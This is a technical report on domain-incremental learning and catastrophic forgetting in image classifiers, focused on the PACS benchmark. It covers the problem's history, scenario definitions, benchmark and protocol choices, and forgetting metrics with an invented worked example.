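# Domain-incremental learning and catastrophic forgetting on PACS and other multi-domain image benchmarks

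## What domain-incremental learning is and what gets forgotten

Domain-incremental learning is the training of one model on several kinds of data in turn, with the same classes throughout, so that it works on every kind at the end. PACS, a common test case, has pictures of seven object types (dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person) in four visual styles. Volpi, Larlus and Rogez (2020), in *Continual Adaptation of Visual Representations via Domain Randomization and Meta-learning*, trained an image classifier on sketches, then cartoons, paintings and photos, using only pictures of the current style at each step. They then tested it on all four styles. It did very well on photos, the most recent style, but far worse on sketches than a classifier trained on all four styles together. Such losses are normal. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *FOGO*, trained on the PACS styles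 in three different orders and measured an average drop of 15.5 percentage points on the earlier styles.

Each style is a domain, a set of images that share a visual style or a recording condition. The model is a neural network with two parts. The backbone holds nearly all the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and turns an image into a list of features. In ResNet-18, the network that Nguyen and colleagues used, there are 512 features. The final classifier layer turns those features into seven scores, one per class, and the model predicts the class with the highest score.

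Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, a number measuring how wrong the scores are on the training images. Fine-tuning is further training that starts from already trained weights. Both PACS experiments start from a network trained to classify images in ImageNet, a very large labelled photo collection, and fine-tune it on one domain after another. This is called naive fine-tuning when nothing in the procedure protects accuracy on the earlier domains. It tends to cause catastrophic forgetting, a sharp fall in accuracy on earlier data. Results are usually compared with joint training, in which the model trains on all domains at once.

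### From addition tables to deep networks

McCloskey and Cohen showed in 1989 that a neural network can quickly forget what it has learned when it trains on something new. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) recounts that Hinton and colleagues had guessed in 1986 that forgetting would be mild, because new learning changes many weights slightly and the effects on old knowledge would mostly cancel out. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes McCloskey and Cohen's experiment. A network learned the 17 "ones" sums (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until it got all of them right, and then trained on the 17 "twos" sums alone. Within one to five learning trials on the new sums, correct answers on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five trials later the figure was 1%, and by trial 15 it was zero.

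Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss of well-learned items in models trained on items one after another. People also lose old associations when they learn new ones, but only gradually, and this contrast led McCloskey and Cohen to call the models' forgetting catastrophic.

French attributed forgetting to the network's single set of shared weights. Because the same weights store everything the network knows, it can generalise to new inputs, but new training can also overwrite old learning. The network has enough capacity for both tasks, since it learns both when their examples are mixed together, as van de Ven and colleagues stress in their 2024 review. Joint training on PACS also produces one network that can handle both sketches and photos, so the forgetting comes from the order of the data.

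A network can retain some of what it learned from old data even when its accuracy on that data is low. French reports that Hetherington and Seidenberg measured how long a network took to relearn material it had apparently forgotten, and found that it was often very quick. Later work found cases where more had been lost.

Catastrophic forgetting has persisted across several generations of models. In 2013 two research groups demonstrated it in the deep networks then becoming popular. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Lou, Guo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a vision-language model with about two billion weights on ten successive groups of image classes. The model still forgot, though less under reinforcement learning than under ordinary supervised training.

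### Three scenarios, and what the model knows at test time

Continual learning is learning from data whose distribution changes over time. It covers quite different problems, and the most widely used way of sorting them comes from *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022). Each part of the training sequence is called a context, and problems are sorted by whether the model is given an example's context at test time and, if not, whether it has to infer it. In the formulas below, X is the set of possible inputs, C the set of contexts and Y the set of answers available within a context.

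| Scenario | A version on PACS | What the model receives at test time | Function to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Sketches, cartoons, paintings, photos in turn | The picture and its style | X × C → Y |
| Domain-incremental | Sketches, cartoons, paintings, photos in turn | The picture only | X → Y |
| Class-incremental | Photos only: dogs and elephants, then giraffes and guitars, then horses, houses and people | The picture only | X → C × Y |

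The task- and domain-incremental versions can use identical training data, but only the task-incremental version provides a label at test time identifying each image's style. With that label, one could train four separate networks, one per style, and never forget anything. Van de Ven and colleagues therefore argue that task-incremental methods should not only avoid forgetting but also beat the separate networks by sharing knowledge between tasks.

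Without the domain label, a method can't simply select the right network for each image. *Remembering by Reconstructing* (2026) describes two options for methods that train a small add-on module for each domain. They can merge the modules, which may reintroduce forgetting, or infer from the image which module to use. Inferring the module is probably easy on PACS, where line drawings look very different from photos, and harder where domains differ by camera or hospital.

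Published papers do not always follow these definitions. *MILE* (2026) lists MDIL, a method for street scenes, under domain-incremental learning, but MDIL receives the domain's identity at test time, which makes it task-incremental by the definitions above. *Domain-Agnostic Incremental Learning for Sound Classification* (2026), which sets out a task for the DCASE audio challenge, separates "domain-aware" from "domain-agnostic" learning. Anyone comparing two results should first check whether each method receives the domain's identity at test time. It also matters whether a method knows during training when one domain ends and the next begins, and van de Ven and colleagues recommend that authors state this explicitly.

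### The problem stated formally

Suppose there are n domains. Domain i has a probability distribution Pᵢ over pairs (x, y), where x is an image and y is its label. Every domain uses the same label set Y. On PACS, n is four and Y has seven classes. At stage i, the learner receives a training set Sᵢ drawn from Pᵢ, starts from the previous stage's weights θᵢ₋₁, and produces new weights θᵢ. The earlier sets S₁ to Sᵢ₋₁ are no longer available.

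Write Lᵢ(θ) for the average loss of a model with weights θ on fresh examples from Pᵢ. Naive fine-tuning lowers Lᵢ at stage i and pays no attention to the other losses. The aim, however, is a final model that does well everywhere, so the quantity to keep small is

(L₁(θₙ) + L₂(θₙ) + … + Lₙ(θₙ)) / n.

The model has forgotten something about domain i if Lᵢ(θⱼ) > Lᵢ(θᵢ) at some later stage j. Volpi and colleagues use this definition for each pair of neighbouring domains. Joint training avoids this problem because it uses all n training sets and can reduce the sum of the losses directly.

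In domain-incremental learning, the look of the images changes between domains, but the rule linking object to label stays the same. Wiewel and Yang (2019), in *Localizing Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, require an input and its counterpart in another domain to have the same label, so a drawn giraffe is still labeled a giraffe. *Privacy-preserving continual learning methods for medical image classification* also requires each class to be equally common in every domain, a condition PACS does not meet.

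Papers also differ in how they combine results across domains. *Language as an Anchor* (2025) tests on the union of the test sets of all domains seen so far, which gives a domain with many test images more weight than the formula above does.

The rule that old data disappear exists partly to keep the problem from becoming joint training, but it also has practical grounds. *Drift-adaptive Representation Preservation for Domain-Incremental Learning* (2026) lists storage costs that grow with the data, privacy concerns, and cases in which nobody may keep past images. Many methods relax the rule by keeping a small sample of old data to mix into later training, which is called replay.

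### Two neighbouring problems that also use PACS

Domain adaptation uses labelled data from a source domain to train a model for a target domain, usually one without labels. On PACS, a model might train on labelled photos and unlabelled sketches, then be scored on sketches alone. According to Wiewel and Yang, this differs from domain-incremental learning because accuracy on the source typically no longer matters after adaptation. Another difference is that adaptation methods can normally use source and target images together. The names can be confusing because Volpi and colleagues call their own problem "continual domain adaptation" although they test on every domain.

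*CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025) defines domain generalization as training on one or more labelled source domains and testing on an unseen one. A typical PACS experiment trains on photos, paintings and cartoons together and tests on sketches. The resulting score measures how well the model classifies images in a style it has never seen. A domain-incremental score on sketches measures how much the model retains of a style it learned earlier, so the two scores are not comparable, even with the same network and test images.

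### Stability against plasticity

A model that learns in sequence needs plasticity, the ability to learn from new data, and stability, the ability to keep what it has learned. Researchers call the tension between them the stability-plasticity dilemma. Freezing every weight after training on sketches prevents forgetting but also prevents the model from learning from photos. Naive fine-tuning is near the other extreme, since the model learns from the photos but tends to forget much of what it learned from the sketches.

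Average accuracy can hide whether a model has forgotten an old task or failed to learn a new one. In their 2024 review, Van de Ven and colleagues compare a model that scores 0% on an old task and 100% on a new one with a model that scores the reverse, and both average 50%.

Volpi and colleagues showed the tension between retention and adaptation at a realistic scale by training a model on four collections of handwritten and printed digits in sequence, from MNIST, which is easy, to SVHN, which is hard. They added a penalty to the training loss with two parts, one to preserve accuracy and one to ease adaptation. With only the preserving part, the final model scored 94.3% on MNIST and 89.5% on SVHN. With only the adapting part, it scored 89.7% and 91.9%. Naive fine-tuning scored lower than either variant on both collections (83.7% and 86.9%), so a better method can improve retention and adaptation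 together, at least when the baseline is this weak.

On PACS, stability seems harder to achieve than plasticity, the ability to keep learning. Nguyen and colleagues tried CBP and FIRE, two methods meant to preserve plasticity. Without replay, CBP ended about level with naive fine-tuning and FIRE ended clearly below it.

### Why a fixed label set usually makes forgetting milder

In the class-incremental version of PACS from the table, the model sees no pictures of dogs while it trains on giraffes and guitars. Every step raises the scores for giraffe and guitar and lowers the score for dog, because "dog" is never the right answer. In the domain-incremental version, the cartoon stage includes dogs, elephants and all the other classes, so training never teaches the model to stop predicting a class.

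Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, measured how strong this effect is. They trained a network on the digits 0 to 4 and then on 5 to 9, with one shared output layer for all ten. Afterwards it classified every test image of an old digit as one of the new ones. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier data, only reduced this to 98.7%. When they restricted the EWC model's outputs to the five old digits, it was right 84.4% of the time. The model had kept most of its ability to tell the old digits apart, but the new digits almost always got higher scores.

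In a longer test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, average forgetting without any protection was 85.8 points with a shared output layer and 16.7 points when each task had its own output layer and the model knew which to use.

Some of the performance drop in class-incremental learning is not forgetting in the strict sense. *Task Confusion and Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Learning* (2024) points out that a model that never saw dogs and guitars together never learned to separate them. *Class-incremental learning* (2020) calls this inter-task confusion, and adds that a bias towards the most recent classes is also specific to this scenario. Wiewel and Yang's measurements on a small network are consistent with this. The layers nearest the output contributed most to the rise in loss on old data in the class-incremental case, whereas in the domain-incremental case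 layers contributed less the closer they were to the output. They caution that such patterns depend heavily on the network and its settings.

A fixed label set does not by itself prevent forgetting. Van de Ven and colleagues split the ten MNIST digits into five pairs and trained a model on the pairs in sequence. In the domain-incremental version, the model chooses between the same two labels for every pair, and naive fine-tuning ended at 60.1% accuracy. In the class-incremental version, it chooses among all ten digits, and naive fine-tuning ended at 19.9%.

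The first figure is almost exactly what a model would score if it were perfect on the last pair and guessed at random on the other four, since (100 + 4 × 50) / 5 = 60. The class-incremental figure matches a model that is perfect on the last pair and always wrong on the rest. On this reading, the model had forgotten the old pairs in both cases, and the first figure is higher only because random guesses were right half the time.

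PACS causes less forgetting because its labels keep their meaning across domains. Pairs of digits are arbitrarily assigned to the same output, whereas a cartoon dog and a photographed dog both have ears, a muzzle and four legs, so some of what helps with one helps with the other. Starting from ImageNet weights probably helps too, so the gap between 15.5 points on PACS and 85.8 on CIFAR-10 is probably not due to the scenario alone, since the CIFAR-10 network was small and not pretrained on ImageNet. The remaining loss on PACS comes mostly from weight changes that suit the new style and harm the old one.

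### Where the problem arises

The most common applied example is driving, where the classes (road, car, pedestrian) stay the same while weather, light and city change. Volpi and colleagues simulate this with street scenes that go from clear to foggy to cloudy. In medicine, the images may change because a hospital replaces a scanner or a model moves to another hospital. The diagnoses stay the same, and privacy rules can prevent anyone from keeping the old images. Detectors of AI-generated images have only two classes, real and fake, but each new image generator leaves different traces, and a detector adapted to the latest generator must still recognize images from older ones.

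## Choosing the images and fixing the training protocol

PACS came out of research on domain generalization. Li, Yang and colleagues (2017) built it in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* because existing benchmarks contained only photos, which differed in camera type or how they were collected. They wanted domains that look very different from each other, including some where images are scarce, such as sketches, because anyone short of photos can collect more.

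### What PACS contains

Li and colleagues kept the seven classes that their sources had in common. The photos came from Caltech256, Sketchy and Google Images, the sketches came from TU-Berlin and Sketchy, and the paintings and cartoons came from Google Images.

| Domain | Images | Share of PACS | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 1,670 | 16.7% | Caltech256, Sketchy, Google Images |
| Art painting | 2,048 | 20.5% | Google Images |
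| Cartoon | 2,344 | 23.5% | Google Images |
| Sketch | 3,929 | 39.3% | Sketchy, TU-Berlin |

The paper gives only the total, 9,991, which is the sum of these four counts. Sketches are the largest domain, although their scarcity elsewhere was part of the reason for building the dataset. Accuracy over the pooled test images therefore gives sketches about 39% of the weight, compared with 25% when each domain counts equally.

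Class sizes are also uneven, most of all among the sketches, which include about 80 houses and 160 people but more than 600 images of every other class. Li and colleagues publish no breakdown by class, so anyone relying on these figures should first count the files in their own copy. If the figures are right, a model could misclassify every sketched house and person and still score 94% on sketches. A random fifth of the sketches would contain about 16 houses, so one image would change the accuracy on that class by about six percentage points. Sketch accuracy is therefore worth reporting by class as well as overall.

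### Benchmarks with more domains or other kinds of change

PACS is small enough to train on many times over, but it has only four domains, and they differ mainly in artistic style.

| Benchmark | Domains | Classes | Images | What changes between domains | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 4 | 7 | 9,991 | Artistic style | Results over many orders at low cost |
| Office-Home | 4 | 65 | 15,588 | Style and background | Learning from few images per class |
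| DomainNet | 6 | 345 | 586,575 | Style, including two kinds of line drawing | Longer sequences with many classes |
| DN4IL | 6 | 100 | Part of DomainNet | As in DomainNet | Much the same at lower cost |
| CORe50 | 11 | 50 | About 165,000 | Background and lighting | Gains on recording conditions never seen in training |
| CDDB-Hard | 5 | 2 | – | The source of the fake images | Whether a detector still recognises old fakes |
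| Digit sets | 4 | 10 | 10,000 or more per domain | Handwriting, print, street signs | The effect of every possible order |

The counts for Office-Home and DomainNet come from *High-Rate Mixout* (2025). *Dual Consolidation for Pre-Trained Model-Based Domain-Incremental Learning* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2024) used both datasets, along with CORe50 and CDDB-Hard, to compare methods that start from a large pretrained network.

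Office-Home has about 60 images per class in each domain, compared with roughly 360 in PACS. DomainNet includes both sketches and doodles from the game *Quick Draw!*, so it can show whether learning one kind of line drawing helps or harms the other. *Server-Proximal Aggregation for Federated Domain-Incremental Learning under Partial Participation* (2026) describes DN4IL as the 100 most representative classes of DomainNet, with redundant classes removed. Choosing among 100 classes is easier than choosing among 345, so DN4IL and DomainNet scores are not directly comparable.

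Different releases of one dataset can also cause confusion, so a paper should name the release it used. For VLCS, a five-class photo benchmark, *High-Rate Mixout* lists 10,729 images and *Server-Proximal Aggregation for Federated Domain-Incremental Learning under Partial Participation* lists 7,486. DomainNet has an officially recommended "cleaned" version, which Zhou and colleagues used.

CORe50 contains video of 50 objects in 11 recording sessions, with about 300 frames per object and session. Models train on eight indoor sessions and are tested on three outdoor ones, so the score measures how well training on a growing range of conditions carries over to new ones. This is closer to domain generalization than to retention. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, a replay method's accuracy averaged 85.6% over all training stages and finished at 92.2%, so it tended to rise over the sequence.

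The Continual Deepfake Detection Benchmark (CDDB) mixes real and generated images to simulate how deepfakes evolve. It has three tracks, one of which is called "Hard." In tests by Zhou and colleagues, naive fine-tuning ended at 50.1% accuracy, about the same as guessing between two classes, while their own method reached 85.1%.

"Digits" benchmarks use different datasets in different papers. *Memory-Integrated Reconfigurable Adapters* (2025) defines iDigits as MNIST, SVHN, MNIST-M and SYN, the same four datasets that Volpi and colleagues used. *Server-Proximal Aggregation* instead combines MNIST, USPS, SVHN and EMNIST. MNIST and EMNIST both contain handwritten digits, so at least one domain shift in that sequence is probably mild.

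### Domain order

Four domains can come in 24 orders, and the order can matter more than the method. Volpi and colleagues trained on the four digit sets from easy to hard and then from hard to easy. MNIST has plain handwritten digits, MNIST-M adds coloured backgrounds, SYN contains computer-generated digits and SVHN has house numbers from street photos. Naive fine-tuning gave these final accuracies:

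| Digit set | MNIST first, SVHN last | SVHN first, MNIST last |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 83.7% | 98.5% |
| MNIST-M | 68.8% | 71.1% |
| SYN | 92.3% | 74.9% |
| SVHN | 86.9% | 54.0% |
| Mean | 82.9% | 74.6% |

Both columns use the same images, network and training method, but their means differ by 8.3 points. Most of the difference comes from SVHN, which scores 33 points lower when it comes first. MNIST loses only 15 points when it moves from last to first.

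Domain order also changes how useful a method appears. Domain randomization, which randomly distorts training images to widen the range of styles the model sees, brought the mean to about 85.4% in both orders. It therefore added 2.5 points in the easy-to-hard order and 10.8 in the reverse. The ranking of methods can change too. The full method of Volpi and colleagues beat a simple penalty on weight changes (combined with the same randomization) by about 2.5 points in the easy-to-hard order, but the two performed equally well in the reverse order.

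Zhou and colleagues ran every method on the same five random domain orders for each benchmark and reported the result for each order. On CDDB-Hard, iCaRL, a method that stores old images, had a final accuracy of 49.8%, 76.3% and 86.1% in the first three orders. CODA-Prompt, which trains small add-ons to a frozen network, scored 72.3%, 73.5% and 76.3%. iCaRL was therefore 22.5 points worse in the first order and 9.8 points better in the third, so a paper that used only one order could have found either method better.

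Reporting the results for each domain order also lets readers catch mistakes. The summary table in Zhou and colleagues lists the accuracy of naive fine-tuning on DomainNet as 28.2% averaged over the stages and 38.8% at the end. In the individual orders, the stage average is higher than the final accuracy (48.0% against 35.8% in the first, for example), so the two numbers are probably swapped in the summary table.

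The order of the domains can affect scores even for a method that cannot forget. SimpleCIL keeps the pretrained backbone frozen and classifies an image by comparing its features with the average features of each class. On Office-Home it finished at 75.7% in every order, but its average over the stages was 71.6%, 68.5% and 76.3% in the first three orders, because the early stages include only the domains seen so far and some domains are easier than others.

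For PACS, Volpi and colleagues chose one order, sketches, cartoons, paintings and photos, so that realism increases over time. This makes the result easy to interpret, but the order ends on the domain most like the ImageNet photos used to pretrain the network. Nguyen and colleagues drew three orders at random. They report about 7.5 minutes of training for their plain baseline, so running all 24 orders on PACS is realistic and would take roughly three hours per method and random seed. Rotating one order to get four takes less compute and puts every domain in each position once.

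DomainNet has 720 possible domain orders, and *Language as an Anchor* tried several of them. PINA, a competing method that trains a small add-on for each domain, did clearly worse when the Quick Draw doodles came first, finishing 4.9 points behind the paper's own method in that order. If only a few orders can be run, varying the first domain is a sensible priority.

### Splitting the images

Li and colleagues split each training domain's images 9 to 1 into training and validation sets, and tested on the entire held-out domain. On their download page, they ask users to keep this official split when reproducing their results.

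The official split does not quite fit domain-incremental learning, where every domain needs both training and test images. Using the official validation images as the test set leaves no images for choosing settings. Researchers can either test on those images and set aside some of the official training images for tuning, or make a new split and publish the list of files. Nguyen and colleagues made their own split, with 80% of the images for training and 20% for testing.

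Small differences between methods are hard to detect on a small test set. If a model's true accuracy is p and the test set has n images, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.9, this is 2.3 points on a tenth of the PACS photos (n = 167) and 1.6 points on a fifth (n = 334). Comparing two methods on the same test images removes part of this noise, but a one-point gain on photos from a single split is still weak evidence that one method is better.

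Video needs more care, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and a random split puts near-copies of the training images into the test set. Volpi and colleagues used the first 70% of each sequence of their simulated driving scenes for training, the next 15% for validation and the last 15% for testing.

### Starting weights and what they may already contain

Most recent experiments start from pretrained weights. PACS, with about 10,000 images, is small for training a deep network from scratch, and in practice a user would start from a pretrained network anyway. Zhou and colleagues give every method the same pretrained backbone, which is the minimum for a fair comparison.

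The pretraining data may already include the styles that the experiment presents as new. Li and colleagues took the paintings and cartoons in PACS from Google Images. A network like CLIP is trained on a very large number of captioned web images, which almost certainly include paintings and cartoons of dogs and horses and may include some PACS files. High accuracy on cartoons at the end of the sequence could then reflect what the network learned in pretraining and retained through the later stages, with little contribution from the method under test.

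ImageNet weights pose a narrower version of this risk, because ImageNet consists mostly of photos. In a comparison by Li and colleagues, one older method that used unaltered ImageNet features scored very well when photos were the held-out domain, which they attributed to the features already being tuned for photos. ImageNet-R, another common benchmark, contains artworks, cartoons and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, so a network pretrained on ImageNet has already learned all 200 classes from photos.

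A frozen baseline shows how much the starting weights can do alone. In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, SimpleCIL plays this part:

| Benchmark | Frozen backbone (SimpleCIL) | Naive fine-tuning | Method of Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 75.7% | 76.2% | 86.9% |
| CORe50 | 74.8% | 76.2% | 94.5% |
| CDDB-Hard | 63.4% | 50.1% | 85.1% |

Fine-tuning the whole network on one domain after another gained about a point over keeping the backbone frozen on Office-Home and CORe50, but was 13 points worse on CDDB-Hard. The 86.9% on Office-Home is less impressive given a starting point of 75.7%, though the 11-point gain is still large.

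The frozen baseline does not show whether the pretraining data contained the test images. If the pretraining set is public, searching it for near-duplicates would answer that. Repeating the experiment with weights pretrained only on photos is a rougher check, since a gain that appears only with web-scale weights is probably due in part to overlap.

### Learning rate and length of training

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Volpi and colleagues divided it by ten after the first domain, so on PACS it went from 0.01 to 0.001. Training on the first domain has to adapt a general-purpose network to seven new classes, while training on later domains only adjusts a classifier that already works. The smaller rate also mildly protects against forgetting, because it keeps the weights closer to their values after the earlier domains. The naive baseline uses the reduced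 rate too, so it probably forgot less than it would have at a constant rate.

Nguyen and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005 on PACS, 20 times smaller than the rate Volpi and colleagues later used. The two rates are not directly comparable because they belong to different optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes. Volpi and colleagues used SGD, which multiplies the gradient by the learning rate. Nguyen and colleagues' baseline used Adam, which first rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size, so a tiny rate in Adam can move the weights as far as a much larger one in SGD.

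Protocols also differ in whether they fix the number of epochs (passes through the training images) or the number of steps. With 15 epochs, batches of 32 and 80% of the images, as in Nguyen and colleagues, the model takes about 630 steps on photos and nearly 1,500 on sketches, so the domain with the most images gets the most weight updates. In their digit experiments, Volpi and colleagues gave every domain 10,000 training images and 3,000 steps, which removes the imbalance. Fixing the number of steps on PACS would also remove it, but the model would then train on each photo more than twice as often as on each sketch.

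### Batch-normalization statistics

ResNet-18 and many similar networks contain batch-normalization layers, which subtract a mean from each internal signal and divide the result by a standard deviation. During training, a layer computes both numbers from the current batch and keeps running averages of them, which it uses at test time. If these averages keep updating through the sequence of domains, they end up describing the last one. For example, if photos come last, the network rescales sketches using the mean and standard deviation of photos.

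Nguyen and colleagues froze the running averages on PACS, which removes this source of forgetting. But averages from ImageNet photos fit none of the later domains exactly, and probably fit sketches worst. Updating them suits each new domain better while the model trains on it.

Freezing a batch-normalization layer's running averages does not freeze its trainable scale and shift for each signal. In a separate experiment on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, Nguyen and colleagues froze the scales and shifts after the first task, following the code of an earlier method. Researchers should report how they handled both the running averages and the scales and shifts. The vision transformers that Zhou and colleagues used normalize each image separately, so they have no running averages to freeze.

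### Memory, and the domain label at test time

If a protocol allows replay, it has to state how many images the model may keep and how it counts them. For Volpi and colleagues, a memory of 100 on PACS means 100 images from each earlier domain, so 300 are available while the model trains on photos. Nguyen and colleagues also report a buffer of 100, but theirs appears to be the total. They give its size as 57.4 MB, which matches 100 images of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values of four bytes each:

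100 × 224 × 224 × 3 × 4 bytes ≈ 57.4 MB.

The same images would take a quarter of the space with ordinary one-byte colour values, so comparisons in megabytes depend partly on the file format. They should also include whatever else a method carries from one domain to the next. EWC stores no images, yet Nguyen and colleagues put its memory at 85.3 MB, about the size of two extra copies of the network. Zhou and colleagues measure memory in a third way, as ten images per class.

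A classifier can have more outputs than classes even when the domain label is withheld at test time. Zhou and colleagues add a new set of outputs for each domain, which would make 28 on PACS after four stages. They predict "dog" when any of the four dog outputs has the highest score.

Other methods predict the domain from the image, and papers on them should report how often the prediction is right. *Language as an Anchor* reports that its method identified the domain of 86.5% of test images on DomainNet and 57.9% on ImageNet-R, which has 15 styles. Its classification accuracy was about 75% on both, so the method must often classify an image correctly even when it gets the style wrong.

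### Tuning without looking at future domains

If a model learns sketches before photos, choosing its settings by final accuracy on all four domains uses information that would not be available while it trains on sketches. The effect can be large. Volpi and colleagues varied the size of the simulated updates their method makes during training and reported final accuracy on every digit set. On MNIST, the first domain, accuracy was 85.5% at the smallest value and 92.0% at the largest. This 6.5-point difference is larger than the gaps between many competing methods.

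Tuning on validation images from the current domain is legitimate. For each CIFAR-100 task, Nguyen and colleagues set aside 5% of the training images and halved the learning rate whenever the loss on them had not improved for six epochs. Loss on these images measures whether the model is learning the new domain but not whether it is forgetting the old ones, so tuning on them alone tends to favour settings that learn fast. If the protocol allows a memory, the experimenter can use some of the stored images to check for forgetting. Without a memory, the experimenter could distort the current images to make an artificial "next domain", train on it briefly and measure the loss on the originals. Volpi and colleagues build a similar simulation into their training method.

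Settings can also be chosen on a different benchmark. Zhou and colleagues tried 25 combinations of their method's two main settings on Office-Home, found that moderate values worked best, and recommend 0.5 for both as a default. Their Office-Home result may therefore be slightly inflated, but their results with the same values on the other three benchmarks are a fairer test. *Language as an Anchor* adjusts the weight of its extra loss term for each dataset, although the best values are close together.

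Baselines need to be tuned as carefully as the new method. On PACS, Nguyen and colleagues ran EWC and two replay methods with their default settings, but used PACS-specific settings for their own optimizer, FOGO. For instance, the setting for how strongly FOGO protects old knowledge was 0.6 for the PACS backbone and 1.0 for CIFAR-10. Some of FOGO's advantage could come from this difference in tuning. Its memory size, at least, was not critical on CIFAR-10, where halving or doubling it changed mean accuracy by at most 1.4 points.

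A defensible procedure for PACS is to fix the network, the split and the domain orders, then choose settings on the digit sets or Office-Home, and finally run PACS once with those settings. Each baseline should get the same number of trial runs as the new method.

### Two PACS protocols side by side

The two PACS experiments that opened this report differ on almost every choice above.

| Choice | Volpi and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues |
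|---|---|---|
| Domain order | Sketches, cartoons, paintings, photos | Three random orders |
| Repetitions | Five runs | Two random seeds per order |
| Network | ImageNet weights; architecture not stated for PACS | ResNet-18 with ImageNet weights |
| Split | Not stated | 80% training, 20% test |
| Optimizer and learning rate | SGD, 0.01, then 0.001 after the first domain | Adam as baseline, 0.00005 |
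| Training length | Not stated | 15 epochs per domain, batches of 32 |
| Batch-normalization averages | Not stated | Frozen |
| Replay memory, where used | 100, 200 or 300 images per domain | 100 images, apparently in total |
| Reported scores | Final accuracy on each domain | Average performance and average forgetting |

Naive fine-tuning ends at a mean of about 80% in the first protocol and 83% in the second. The gap could come from the order, the network, the learning rate, the frozen averages or the test images, and neither paper separates their effects. On digits, reversing the order alone made a difference of 8.3 points.

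Gains over each paper's own baseline also depend on the protocol, so comparing them does not solve the problem. Domain randomization gained 2.5 points on digits in one order and 10.8 in the other, and a replay gain from 300 stored images is not comparable with one from 100.

The ± figures also describe different things. Volpi and colleagues use the same order in all five runs, so their spread reflects only random variation in training. The spread in Nguyen and colleagues also includes the effect of order, so it will tend to be wider for the same method. A difference between methods that is large relative to the first kind of ± may be well within the second.

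Comparing a new method with both papers requires running it under both protocols, with naive fine-tuning alongside as a check. Reproducing the protocol of Volpi and colleagues means guessing the network, the split, the training length and the treatment of batch normalization, then adjusting the guesses until naive fine-tuning comes close to the published figures.

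## Measuring forgetting, with a worked example on PACS

Testing a model on all four PACS domains after each of the four training stages gives sixteen accuracies. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, arranged such scores in a matrix, and most measures of forgetting are averages over some of its entries. The entry in row s and column j, written a(s, j), is the accuracy on domain j after the model has trained on the first s domains.

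The matrix below is an invented example, in percent.

| After training on | Sketches | Cartoons | Paintings | Photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 94 | 40 | 30 | 35 |
| then cartoons | 86 | 90 | 50 | 60 |
| then paintings | 80 | 92 | 88 | 90 |
| then photos | 72 | 82 | 80 | 98 |

The diagonal (94, 90, 88, 98) gives the accuracy on each domain right after training on it. Entries below the diagonal are for domains learned earlier, and entries above it are for domains the model has not trained on yet.

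### Final accuracy and the average over stages

Final average accuracy is the mean of the bottom row:

A = [a(n, 1) + a(n, 2) + … + a(n, n)] / n

Here it is (72 + 82 + 80 + 98) / 4 = 83.0.

Many papers also report what *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls average incremental accuracy. This is the mean accuracy over the domains learned so far, computed after each stage and then averaged over stages. In the example, the stage means are 94, 88, 86.7 and 83.0, and their average is 87.9.

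This measure gives more weight to earlier domains. Sketches count in all four stage means and are the only domain in the first, so they carry 52% of the total weight, compared with 27% for cartoons, 15% for paintings and 6% for photos. A sequence that starts with an easy domain can therefore score higher without producing a better final model.

### Forgetting and backward transfer

Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, define the forgetting of a domain as its best accuracy at any earlier stage minus its final accuracy. Average forgetting is the mean over all domains except the last:

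F = mean over j < n of [max over s < n of a(s, j) − a(n, j)]

In the example, forgetting is 94 − 72 = 22 points for sketches, 92 − 82 = 10 for cartoons and 88 − 80 = 8 for paintings, so the average is F = 13.3 points.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato had earlier proposed backward transfer, which compares the final accuracy with the accuracy straight after training on the domain:

B = mean over j < n of [a(n, j) − a(j, j)]

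The three differences are −22, −8 and −8, so B = −12.7. A negative value means that, on average, later training lowered accuracy on earlier domains. The two measures differ for cartoons because accuracy on them rose by two points during the paintings stage before it fell.

Chaudhry and colleagues prefer the maximum because backward transfer ignores such gains. In their own example, accuracy on a task goes from 0.7 to 0.8, then 0.6, then 0.5. Forgetting is 0.3, but backward transfer is only −0.2. On small test sets, though, the best of several noisy scores tends to be higher than the model's true accuracy, so F comes out slightly too high, and more so if the experimenter tests often.

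Final accuracy and average forgetting together show how well the model did on each domain at its best. Adding the losses back gives the mean of the best accuracies:

mean best accuracy = A + F × (n − 1) / n

In the example this is 83.0 + 0.75 × 13.3 = 93.0. The formula is useful when a paper publishes only A and F. For naive fine-tuning on PACS, Nguyen and colleagues report 83.3% and 15.5 points. If the paper uses the standard definitions, the best accuracies averaged about 94.9%, so the model learned the domains well and lost accuracy afterwards.

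### Forward transfer, and one name for several formulas

Forward transfer uses the entries above the diagonal. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato take the accuracy on each domain just before the model trains on it, subtract the accuracy of a randomly initialised network, and average the differences. With seven classes, that baseline is about 14.3%, so forward transfer in the example is (40 + 50 + 90) / 3 − 14.3 = 45.7 points. Volpi and colleagues measured a real entry of this kind. Their model, trained only on sketches, classified 31.3% of cartoons correctly, about 17 points above chance.

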